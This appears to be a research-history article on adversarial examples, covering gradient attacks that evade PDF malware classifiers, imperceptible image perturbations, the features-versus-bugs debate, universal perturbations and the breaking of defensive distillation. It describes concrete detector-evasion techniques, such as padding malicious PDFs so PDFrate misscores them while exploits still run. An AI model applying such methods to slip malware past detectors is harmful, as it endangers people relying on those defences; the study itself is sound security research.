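2. Rescale the gradient to a length of 1 and take a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers the score.
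3. If the step has gone further than dₘₐₓ from x⁰, move the point back to the edge of the permitted region. This is called projection.
4. Compute the gradient at the new point and repeat, until a step hardly changes the score.

Some features, such as the number of times a keyword occurs, can take only whole numbers. For these features, the attacker chooses the permitted change closest to the direction of descent.

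For an RBF SVM, each training example zᵢ contributes −2γ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, zᵢ)(x − zᵢ) to the gradient, where γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Gradient descent therefore moves the file away from malicious examples and towards legitimate ones, with distant examples having little influence. The best direction differs from file to file and changes as the file moves, so copying a single harmless file into 5,000 others can't reproduce these moves.

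Golland's *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, the paper that inspired this attack, had used the same direction more than a decade earlier to interpret classifiers rather than evade them. She had trained an RBF SVM to distinguish schizophrenia patients from healthy people by the shape of the hippocampus, a brain structure. Medical researchers couldn't learn how the shapes differed from the classifier's predictions alone. So for a given hippocampus, Golland looked for a small change that would make it look more like one from the other group, with as little irrelevant change as possible.

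A kernel SVM is linear in a transformed space, where only movement along its weight vector w affects the score. A point moved along w might not correspond to any real input, so Golland looked for the small step in the original space that, once transformed, deviates least from the direction of w. In general this means finding an eigenvector of a matrix, but she proved that for linear and RBF kernels the step follows the gradient of the score. In the brain scans, the main change this method identified was in the bulbous head of the hippocampus.

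Golland also noticed that the gradient of an RBF classifier far from the boundary could shrink to a tenth of its size at the boundary. This hardly mattered for her purpose, since she recommended studying examples close to the boundary. But an attacker has to start from his malicious file, which may be far from the boundary.

### The mimicry term

Gradient descent can get stuck in a flat area or a shallow dip where the file still counts as malicious. It can also wander into a region with almost no training data, where the score means little. An attacker who works on a surrogate has particular reason to avoid such regions, since the surrogate and the real classifier may disagree there. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the quantity that the attacker minimises:

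F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ. Each contributes almost 1 if x is very close to it and almost nothing if x is far away, and h sets how fast the contribution fades with distance. The sum estimates how dense legitimate samples are around x, so lowering F pulls the file towards areas where such samples are common. λ sets the strength of the pull, and setting it to zero removes the term.

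Biggio and colleagues called this the mimicry component, after earlier attacks that disguised malicious network traffic as normal traffic. Unlike Šrndić and Laskov's copying, it draws the malicious file toward many legitimate files at once, most strongly toward nearby ones, and the classifier's gradient still influences every step. The file takes a less direct route to a low score, so the attacker may need to make more changes.

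### The test on PDF files

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection called Contagio and 500 harmless ones from the web. They randomly split these into 500 training files and 500 test files, and repeated the split five times. They represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but couldn't remove any, because removing an object can corrupt a PDF, whereas the format makes it easy to append a new version with extra objects. They set each classifier's threshold so that 0.5% of legitimate files were wrongly flagged, and measured the share of malicious files the classifier missed. Each test set contained only about 250 legitimate files, so 0.5% is one or two files, which makes the threshold rather imprecise even after averaging over five splits.

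With full knowledge and no mimicry term, the attacker almost always evaded the linear SVM after 5 to 10 keyword additions, however strongly the SVM had been regularised. A linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack repeatedly added the same keyword, usually /Linearized, which marks a PDF arranged for fast viewing on the web. The RBF SVM also failed, but it was harder to evade, so the belief that nonlinear models resist evasion was partly true, at least against this version of the attack.

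The mimicry term slowed the attack on the linear SVM, where descent on the score alone already led directly to a low score. But it made evading the RBF SVM significantly more likely in the case that Biggio and colleagues single out, because descent on the score alone had been getting stuck before the files crossed the decision boundary.

The attacker needed little information. In the limited-knowledge version, he trained his surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target classifier, which had itself been trained on 500. Without the mimicry term, attacking the surrogate worked only slightly less often than attacking with full knowledge. Using the files' true labels instead gave similar results, since the target had labelled nearly all of them correctly. But the attacker's files came from the same two sources as the target's training data, and a real attacker might not find such a good match.

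### Neural networks that seemed safe

Although the paper demonstrates that gradient attacks work, neural networks seemed "much more robust" than SVMs when the attack lacked the mimicry term. For most malicious files, the attack stopped after a few steps without evading detection.

The formula for the gradient explains why. The networks had one hidden layer, and the slope of the score with respect to feature j was

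∂g/∂xⱼ = g(1 − g) × Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖⱼ

Here δₖ is the output of hidden unit k, vₖⱼ is the unit's weight on feature j, and wₖ is the unit's weight in the final score. An S-shaped curve keeps g and every δₖ between 0 and 1. When g is 0.5, which favors neither class, the factor g(1 − g) equals 0.25. When g is 0.999, which marks a file as almost certainly malicious, the factor is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. Hidden units with outputs near 0 or 1 shrink the gradient further. The attack rescales every gradient to the same length, but this doesn't help much where the score is nearly flat, because a step of ordinary length barely lowers the score and the attack then stops.

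The mimicry term doesn't depend on the network's gradient, so it kept moving the file towards legitimate samples across the plateau until the score began to fall, and the attack then evaded the networks too. Biggio and colleagues concluded that an attacker could evade both SVMs and neural networks with high probability, even with only a small surrogate dataset. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) includes a later summary that does mention the attack's initial failure.

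Another remedy would have been to minimise the weighted sum that enters the final S-shaped curve, instead of g itself. A lower sum always means a lower score, and the sum's gradient doesn't contain the factor g(1 − g). This would have removed one cause of the plateau, but not the flattening caused by the hidden units.

Anyone who ran only the plain gradient attack could easily have concluded that neural networks were safe, much as Šrndić and Laskov concluded from a copying attack that RBF SVMs were safe. Both attacks failed because of their own limitations. Deep-learning researchers later found the same problem with defences that hid a network's gradient without removing its mistakes, and called it gradient masking.

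### A three that passes for a seven

Before the PDF test, Biggio and colleagues illustrated their attack on handwritten digits. They trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a correctly classified 3 using full knowledge of the SVM. They limited the ℓ1 distance between the original and altered images to 5,000 grey levels, which would be enough to turn about 20 pixels from black (0) to white (255). The attack reached this limit in 500 steps of 10 levels each.

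Without the mimicry term, the SVM reliably classified the image as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. With the term, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a blend of a 3 and a 7. The changes were plainly visible in both cases, and the classifier was linear. Both facts matter for later claims about what this picture anticipated. Biggio and colleagues called it a toy example and made no attempt to hide the changes from a human viewer. They used the pictures to show the mimicry term's effect on the attack, which would be hard to see in a list of PDF keywords.

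### The attack on PDFrate

The 2013 PDF experiments used only the researchers' own classifiers. For their next study, *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov chose PDFrate, a public website built by someone else that scored uploaded PDF files. It used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and the score was the percentage of trees that voted "malicious". The forest used 202 features, such as the length of the author's name and the number of fonts. Šrndić and Laskov could work out 135 of these from the published descriptions and could change 68, 33 of which they could only increase.

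Šrndić and Laskov changed the features PDFrate used without altering the exploit. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file, where a trailer gives the location of an index of the file's objects, and then jumps to that index. PDFrate scanned the file from beginning to end. They therefore inserted dummy text between the index and the trailer, where PDFrate would count it but a PDF reader would skip it. They confirmed with a separate analysis service that the exploits still worked.

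The features were so interdependent that a file could rarely match the attack's target values exactly. Adding text to one field, for instance, also changed the file's size and the relative positions of its objects. In one case the target file size was −426,760. Šrndić and Laskov ignored impossible values like this and matched the rest as closely as they could.

They trained an RBF SVM as a surrogate because decision trees have no gradient to follow, then ran the attack of Biggio and colleagues on it and uploaded the results to PDFrate. They also tried an improved form of copying, which imitated 30 harmless files in turn and kept the version that did best against a local classifier. The 100 malicious files they started from were already in PDFrate's training set, which should have made them harder to disguise, and 97 of them initially scored 100%.

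An attacker who knew only the features and had to collect his own training files lowered the median score to 34% with the gradient attack and 42% with copying. With PDFrate's training files, the gradient attack lowered it to 29%. Copying did best when the attacker also knew the type of classifier and could build his own version of PDFrate to test against. The median was then 28%, only a little lower than the gradient attack achieved with far less information. If PDFrate had flagged files only when at least half of its trees classified them as malicious, at least three-quarters of the disguised files would have passed in every setting except copying with knowledge of the features alone.

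The surrogate's training data mattered more here than in the 2013 test. An SVM trained on files that Šrndić and Laskov had collected was only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training files. A local random forest trained on their own files gave one batch of disguised files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave it 37%. With PDFrate's training files, the two medians were 29% and 28%. An attacker without those files could still do considerable damage but would overestimate its extent.

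PDFrate's designers, Smutz and Stavrou, had proposed defending it by disguising some of the malicious training files in the way they expected an attacker to. Šrndić and Laskov tested this defence on a local copy of PDFrate. It worked well when the attacker used the expected disguise, but accuracy fell below 10% against their copying attack. Training on files disguised by that attack restored the accuracy, so the defence depended on how well the defender anticipated the next attack.

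The surrogate was itself an RBF SVM, the type of classifier Šrndić and Laskov had earlier described as almost immune to sophisticated attacks. The version trained on PDFrate's own data initially placed all 100 malicious files on the malicious side of its boundary, but the gradient attack moved every one far onto the harmless side. Šrndić and Laskov wrote that the attack would very likely have achieved perfect evasion if PDFrate had used this SVM. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 survey of attacks on PDF detectors, also describes a gradient attack that completely evaded an ensemble of SVMs it targeted directly.

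The comparison with 2013 isn't exact, because the surrogate used 135 features instead of 6,087 paths, and the attacker could lower some feature values as well as raise them. Šrndić and Laskov neither cited their earlier detector nor ran the new attack on it, so their results reversed their earlier position without an explicit retraction. The results overturned the general claim that an RBF kernel protects an SVM from evasion, but the experiment didn't test how much the kernel had protected that particular detector.

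## Imperceptible changes to images, 2013 to 2014

In December 2013, three months after Biggio and colleagues presented their gradient attack on PDF detectors, Szegedy and colleagues posted a paper about what deep networks represent. Earlier researchers had interpreted each unit separately, by finding the images that activated it most strongly and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random combinations of units and found that those images had just as much in common. In a network trained to recognize digits, one random combination responded to a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in single units.

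The other half of the paper was about how stable a network's answer is when an image changes slightly. Kernel methods generally assume that inputs very near a training example belong to the same class as that example. Researchers took it for granted that deep networks could handle such nearby images, and hoped they would also recognise images far from any training example, such as the same object from a new angle.

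### Searching for the nearest mistake

To test this, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here x is an image with m pixel values, r is the change, f is the classifier, and l is the wrong label. The last condition keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1). The problem is hard to solve directly because f jumps from one label to another and has no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with the network's loss for l, which is low when the network assigns that label confidently:

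minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The number c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the image. A very high c leaves the image almost unchanged, with its original label, while a very low c lets the search change the image freely. Szegedy and colleagues tried different values of c and ran an optimiser called L-BFGS for each, which uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the function curves. The paper describes the aim as finding the smallest c that works, but this must be a slip, since the nearest image should come from the largest c that still produces the wrong label. The search can also miss the nearest image because a network's loss has many local minima, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the distance to that image.

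They applied the search to small networks for MNIST digits, to AlexNet, a large network for ImageNet photographs, and to a network with about a billion weights that had learned from ten million YouTube images. The search succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet labelled a random selection of altered photographs "ostrich". The root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, which corresponds to less than 2 of the 255 grey levels.

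| Model for MNIST | Error on ordinary test digits | Average distortion that makes every training digit fail |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Softmax, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Softmax, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder layer with softmax on top | 1.9% | 0.086 |

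The softmax models have no hidden layer, so they are linear classifiers. The two-layer networks made less than a quarter as many mistakes on ordinary digits as the best softmax model, yet changes of almost the same size made them fail. On this evidence, hidden layers neither caused nor removed the weakness. The paper therefore already showed that a classical model had the same problem, although its abstract mentions only deep networks. With a stronger penalty on large weights, it took larger changes to cause errors, but accuracy fell considerably.

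The distortions for digits were roughly nine times as large as for AlexNet, so the claim that the changes are invisible rests mainly on the photographs. But the digit distortions were smaller than the random noise the models could tolerate. Noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the two-layer networks, while tailored changes of about 0.06 made them misread every digit. Noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but 51% of them still got the right label.

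### Mistakes that networks share

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether such errors were accidents of a single training run. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, altered test digits to fool a network trained on one half, and then gave the altered digits to other networks.

| Network that receives the altered digits | Error, smallest changes (0.06) | Error, enlarged changes (0.1) |
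|---|---|---|
| The network they targeted | 100% | 100% |
| A network of another size, trained on half A | 26.2% | 98% |
| A network of the same size, trained on half B | 5.9% | 43% |
| The half-B network, given random noise instead | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The half-B network did only slightly worse with the smallest changes than with noise, so the claim that networks share their mistakes depends largely on the enlarged changes. When Szegedy and colleagues compared different kinds of model, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. Some of these rates overstate the effect of the changes. The strongly penalised softmax model misread 21.1% of the digits altered to fool the smaller two-layer network, but it also misread 21.2% of the unaltered digits.

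### The nearest error and the most confident error

A minimum-distance attack leaves the input at the boundary of the classifier it targets, and another classifier's boundary usually lies in a slightly different place. Suppose a linear classifier gives an input a score of 3 and its weights have an ℓ2 length of 2. Moving the input directly against the weights lowers the score fastest, by 2 per unit of distance. The smallest change that brings the score to 0 therefore has length 3/2 = 1.5. A maximum-confidence attack allowed to move the input a distance of 2 uses the full distance and brings the score to 3 − 4 = −1.

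If a second classifier scores every input 0.5 higher, the input at 0 scores 0.5 and is classified correctly, but the input at −1 scores −0.5 and is still misclassified. The enlarged digits probably fooled more networks for the same reason.

The minimum-distance attack measures how sensitive a classifier is around a particular input, without requiring a limit on the size of the change to be chosen beforehand. This suited Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying the networks themselves. The maximum-confidence attack measures how much damage an attacker can do within a given limit, which is what the owner of a malware detector needs to know.

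Biggio and Roli recommend repeating an attack with larger and larger changes to the input and plotting the results as a "security evaluation curve". They did this for the vision system of a humanoid robot that recognises 28 kinds of object. Rejecting inputs that looked unlike the training data protected the system against small changes but not larger ones, so a test limited to small changes would have been misleading.

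In principle, the exact minimum distance for every input is enough to draw much of this curve, because an attack with a given budget succeeds on all inputs whose minimum distance is smaller. Researchers lose this information when they report only the average distance. For example, four inputs with minimum distances of 1, 1, 1 and 9 have the same average as four inputs with distances of 3 each, but an attack with a budget of 2 succeeds on three inputs in the first set and none in the second.

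Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be perturbed as little as possible. That is a fair warning for anyone assessing security, but Biggio and Roli acknowledge that Szegedy and colleagues had a different purpose.

### What the security work had not predicted

By 2013, security researchers knew that an attacker could evade a classifier that had done well in testing, even if he had only a surrogate model trained on other data. But their examples were easy to explain, because nobody thought that a spam filter, for instance, understood messages. It relies on words that tend to appear in spam or in legitimate mail, and a spammer can change those words.

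The success of deep networks on photographs suggested that they had learned to recognise the objects. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected that changing a label would require visible changes to the background or to the object's shape. The security papers gave no reason to expect otherwise. They measured a change by how much it hindered the attacker, and the image of a 3 that Biggio and colleagues altered looked plainly different from the original. Researchers working on spam or PDF files did not face the question of whether a highly accurate model might fail on an image that a person could not tell from the original.

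The photographs also had no malicious class. An evasion attack on a spam filter moves messages in one direction, from spam to legitimate, and the filter's owner can anticipate who will attempt it. Szegedy and colleagues could start their search from an ordinary picture of a bus and aim for almost any label. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states that in standard networks, any image is close to images of any other class.

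The shared mistakes were less new. Biggio and colleagues had already fooled classifiers with attacks developed on surrogates trained on different files, though each surrogate was of the same type as its target. Szegedy and colleagues newly showed that networks of different designs shared errors even though nobody had trained them to imitate one another, but they measured this only on MNIST digits.

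Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for how a network could generalise well and still have errors close to nearly every test image. They suggested that the errors might be extremely rare but spread everywhere, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a change to its input. For a layer that computes max(0, Wx + b), the limit is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W can stretch any input. The limits for AlexNet's eight such layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is almost 800,000. These limits allow a tiny change to have a huge effect, but they don't show that any actual change does, or explain why different networks make the same mistakes.

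### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that networks behave almost linearly, remains a standard one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, presents it as the account that followed the original discovery. But it doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that such weights make the network more accurate.

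They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

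A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Suppose two features both have an average agreement of 0.5. If the attacker can shift one by at most 0.1, its agreement stays at or above 0.4, so it is robust. If the attacker can shift the other by 2, its agreement falls to −1.5, and it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because it uses only their agreement on unaltered images.

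Ilyas and colleagues worked out the consequences for two classes whose examples follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. If the inputs vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance. For example, x₁ might average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while x₂ averages 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights are then 1 and 100. Either input alone gives an accuracy of 84%, and together they give 92%. An average example of the class with positive averages scores 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, so an attacker can change its label by lowering x₂ by just over 0.02. Changing the label through x₁ alone would require lowering it by more than 2.

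The classifier used earlier to illustrate Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting also had weights of 1 and 100, but its large weight did not improve accuracy and was probably the result of overfitting. Here the large weight raises accuracy by eight percentage points. The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions. If adversarial changes exploit only overfitting, the patterns they add should be useless for classifying new images, but if they exploit non-robust features, another network should be able to learn from those patterns.

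### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with training images that all appear to have the wrong label. They picked a wrong class for each image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned it to that class, and then labeled it with that class. A picture that a person would still easily recognize as a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

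| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The test with fixed wrong labels is harder because, if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network could reach 43.7% only by learning from the faint alterations and relying on them more than on the visible animal. This is strong evidence that the alterations contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

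In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the patterns used by a network that had been trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attacks. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's patterns instead, the new network had good accuracy but almost no resistance. The training images therefore affect how vulnerable a network becomes, even when the training method stays the same.

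Non-robust features would also explain why networks share mistakes, since networks trained on similar data should find similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50, a common deep network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

### Features and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to the paper. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With random labels, it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so some of the new network's accuracy didn't require non-robust features. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the ImageNet figure. The leakage looks more serious when compared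 with the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%. With the fixed wrong labels, however, his classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so his objection doesn't undermine that version of the experiment. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed it for this reason.

Alternatively, the new network may just be copying the old one, which had in effect chosen its labels. In their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't just be recovering the old one's weights. If it is copying the old network's features instead, that fits their original claim.

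*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised a more fundamental objection by constructing adversarial examples without useful features. Nakkiran's attack pushed an image towards the wrong class for one network while keeping the predictions of ten other networks correct. To compare it with the usual gradient attack, he repeated the relabelling experiment with both on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255.

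| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual gradient attack | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's attack worked almost as well as the usual one, but another network trained on the resulting images learned nothing about the target class. It learned the wrong labels, as a person would have.

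He also showed that vulnerability can arise even when the data contains no fragile patterns. The task was to tell black images from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A classifier for this task could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a deep network that had fitted nearly all of the 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, failed when pixels changed by 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. This fits Tanay and Griffin's explanation that overfitting moves the boundary close to the data.

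Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist, since they had claimed only that useful features are one cause. They regard Nakkiran's result as further evidence that usefulness and shared mistakes are linked, because examples that don't fool other networks are also useless for training them. This seems right, but it makes their conclusion weaker than their paper's title. The relabelling experiment shows that adversarial changes can contain useful patterns, but not what share of a network's vulnerability those patterns cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) addresses this problem with a measure, based on ensembles of networks, that separates examples that exploit non-robust features from those that exploit bugs.

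Nakkiran's criticism of the definition is harder to answer. He points out that for any robust feature, one can construct another function that has the same values on all real data but changes abruptly very close to those data points. That function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition doesn't fully capture the intuitive idea, and they rely on the experiments to show that networks learn more meaningful fragile patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers one hypothesis about these patterns, which is that non-robust features respond to small details entangled with larger patterns a person would recognise.

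### Good words and non-robust features

Non-robust features closely resemble Lowd and Meek's good words, though this parallel is an inference from the two sets of results, not a claim from either. Suppose that "campus" occurs in 30% of legitimate messages and 1% of spam. A filter is right to treat it as a sign of legitimate mail. But spammers can easily add the word, and if they all do, it will occur in 100% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail. It will then mislead the filter, just as a non-robust feature misleads a classifier under attack. Biggio and colleagues similarly noted that the PDF keywords /Comment and /PageLayout occur mainly in legitimate files but are easy to add to malicious ones.

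The parallel may also explain why better training on the same data doesn't remove the problem. Ignoring "campus" would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail, so a learning method that optimizes only for accuracy will use the word.

The security work differs from the image research in two important ways. First, people can read good words, and the designers of a spam filter knew it relied on them because they had chosen words as its features, whereas nobody had chosen the fragile patterns in photographs or knew they were there. Second, the security work had no equivalent of the relabelling experiment. Lowd and Meek retrained their filters on disguised spam, but they labelled it correctly, to stop the attack. If they had labelled it legitimate and tested the new filter on ordinary mail, they could have measured how much a filter can learn from good words alone.

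### One change for most photographs

Good words have another property that turned out to matter for images, since one list can disguise many messages. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change v that would alter a network's label for most photographs:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is the maximum size of the perturbation v, and 1 − δ is the share of images whose label should change. They started with v = 0 and went through a set of 10,000 photographs. Whenever v failed to change a photograph's label, they calculated the smallest extra change that would, added it to v, and shrank the result if it exceeded ξ. They repeated this until v changed the labels of the required share of the set.

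With a limit of 10 grey levels per pixel, the resulting changes altered the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. A change calculated for the network VGG-19 also altered more than half of the labels given by each of the five other networks. For GoogLeNet, a change calculated from only 500 photographs altered the labels of over 30% of new ones, even though those 500 can't have represented most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes well. The networks gave most of the altered photographs one of a few dominant labels.

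These rates are a little easier to achieve than error rates, because changing a photograph's wrong label to another wrong one also counts as a success.

Universal changes are unsurprising for a linear classifier with two classes, because the best direction in which to change an input is the same for every input. Lowd and Meek in effect measured a universal change when they counted the words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so the directions in which it is weak might have had nothing in common across images.

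Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the direction of the smallest change that altered the network's label for each of many photographs, to see how much these directions had in common. Most lay close to a low-dimensional space. A random change from a 100-dimensional space of this kind altered 38% of labels, compared with 10% for a completely random change of the same length. Their best universal change altered about 85% at that length, so the shared space explains only part of its effect.

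Later researchers proposed more specific causes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports a follow-up in which the same group found shared directions along which the network's boundary curves sharply. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Jetley and colleagues' finding that the directions that give a network its high accuracy also make it vulnerable, which agrees well with Ilyas and colleagues' account. The 2021 survey also reports that a network's output for an altered photograph is closer to its output for the universal change alone than to its output for the original photograph, so the change behaves like a strong feature even though a person can hardly see it.

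### The geometry of high dimensions

Random noise does much less harm than a tailored change because most of its effects cancel out, as they do for a linear classifier. In an image with d pixel values, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest tailored change to reach the decision boundary. For ImageNet photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the necessary length at about 20,000, ten times the length of their universal change.

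This explains the gap between noise and attack, but not why the boundary is so close. Some theorists tried to derive that from dimension too, using a result called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region that takes up more than a tiny share of the space. If a classifier errs on such a region, almost every input is close to an error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a similar general claim about the standard design for image networks.

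Ilyas and colleagues object that such theories often don't match what happens in practice. In their experiment with rebuilt images, the network became much more robust even though the number of pixels and the training method stayed the same. Dimension alone therefore can't determine how vulnerable a network is. Human vision is also hard to explain with these theories, because the changes that fool networks don't fool people looking at the same photographs.

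*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* bases its explanation on this difference between people and networks. The relevant dimension is that of the perceptual manifold, roughly the set of images that a network or a person would assign to a given class, rather than the number of pixels. This set has far more dimensions for networks than for people, so many that it comes close to almost every image. Even highly robust networks differ enormously from people in this respect. The paper presents closing this gap as a likely prerequisite for solving adversarial examples, which is a more cautious claim than its title makes.

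Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A small change to one feature then also affects others, and an attacker might combine many such side effects. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a real image network, they tested only whether making the network more robust changed its superposition, and it did. The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability therefore comes from toy models.

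Gorton and Lewis's hypothesis might connect the two halves of the 2013 paper, since a network that stores features in overlapping directions would also have meaningful combinations of units. But they write that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism.

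## Defences that only blocked the attacker's gradient

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is poor, and the model's accuracy looks the same in both cases. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov concluded that their RBF detector was secure because a poor attack had failed against it, and researchers who defended deep networks made the same mistake for years. Most of their attacks followed the network's gradient, and many of their defences relied on gradient masking, which made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the inputs that fooled the network.

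### Defensive distillation

The best-known case is the defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed. The last layers of a network compute a score zᵢ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at T = 100.

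Other researchers had used distillation to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot and colleagues kept the size the same and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
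4. Set the temperature back to 1 to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues hoped the second, distilled network would be less overconfident and would react less to small changes in its input. They also calculated that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature T shrinks the gradient of the probabilities. They expected this effect to survive the return to T = 1 but said this needed further analysis.

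The test of the defence used an attack that changes up to 112 of an image's most influential pixel values, each by a large amount. For 100 images from each dataset, the attack aimed for each of the nine wrong labels in turn.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
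| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. At T = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undefended network. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. In hindsight it was a warning, because they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't store numbers that small at full precision.

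They also reported that an attacker had to change about nine times as many pixels on MNIST as before. But they estimated this number with the same attack, so they couldn't tell whether the nearest error was far away or the attack had failed to find a closer one. They wrote of an attacker who knew about the defence that "it is not clear how he could exploit this". In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

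### Attacking the logits

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified a standard attack by scaling down the logits before the softmax and making two other minor changes. The modified attack made the network give 96.4% of images the wrong label the attacker had chosen, and it changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

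This worked because a network trained at temperature T learns logits about T times as large, which cancels out the division by T, as their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), explains. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

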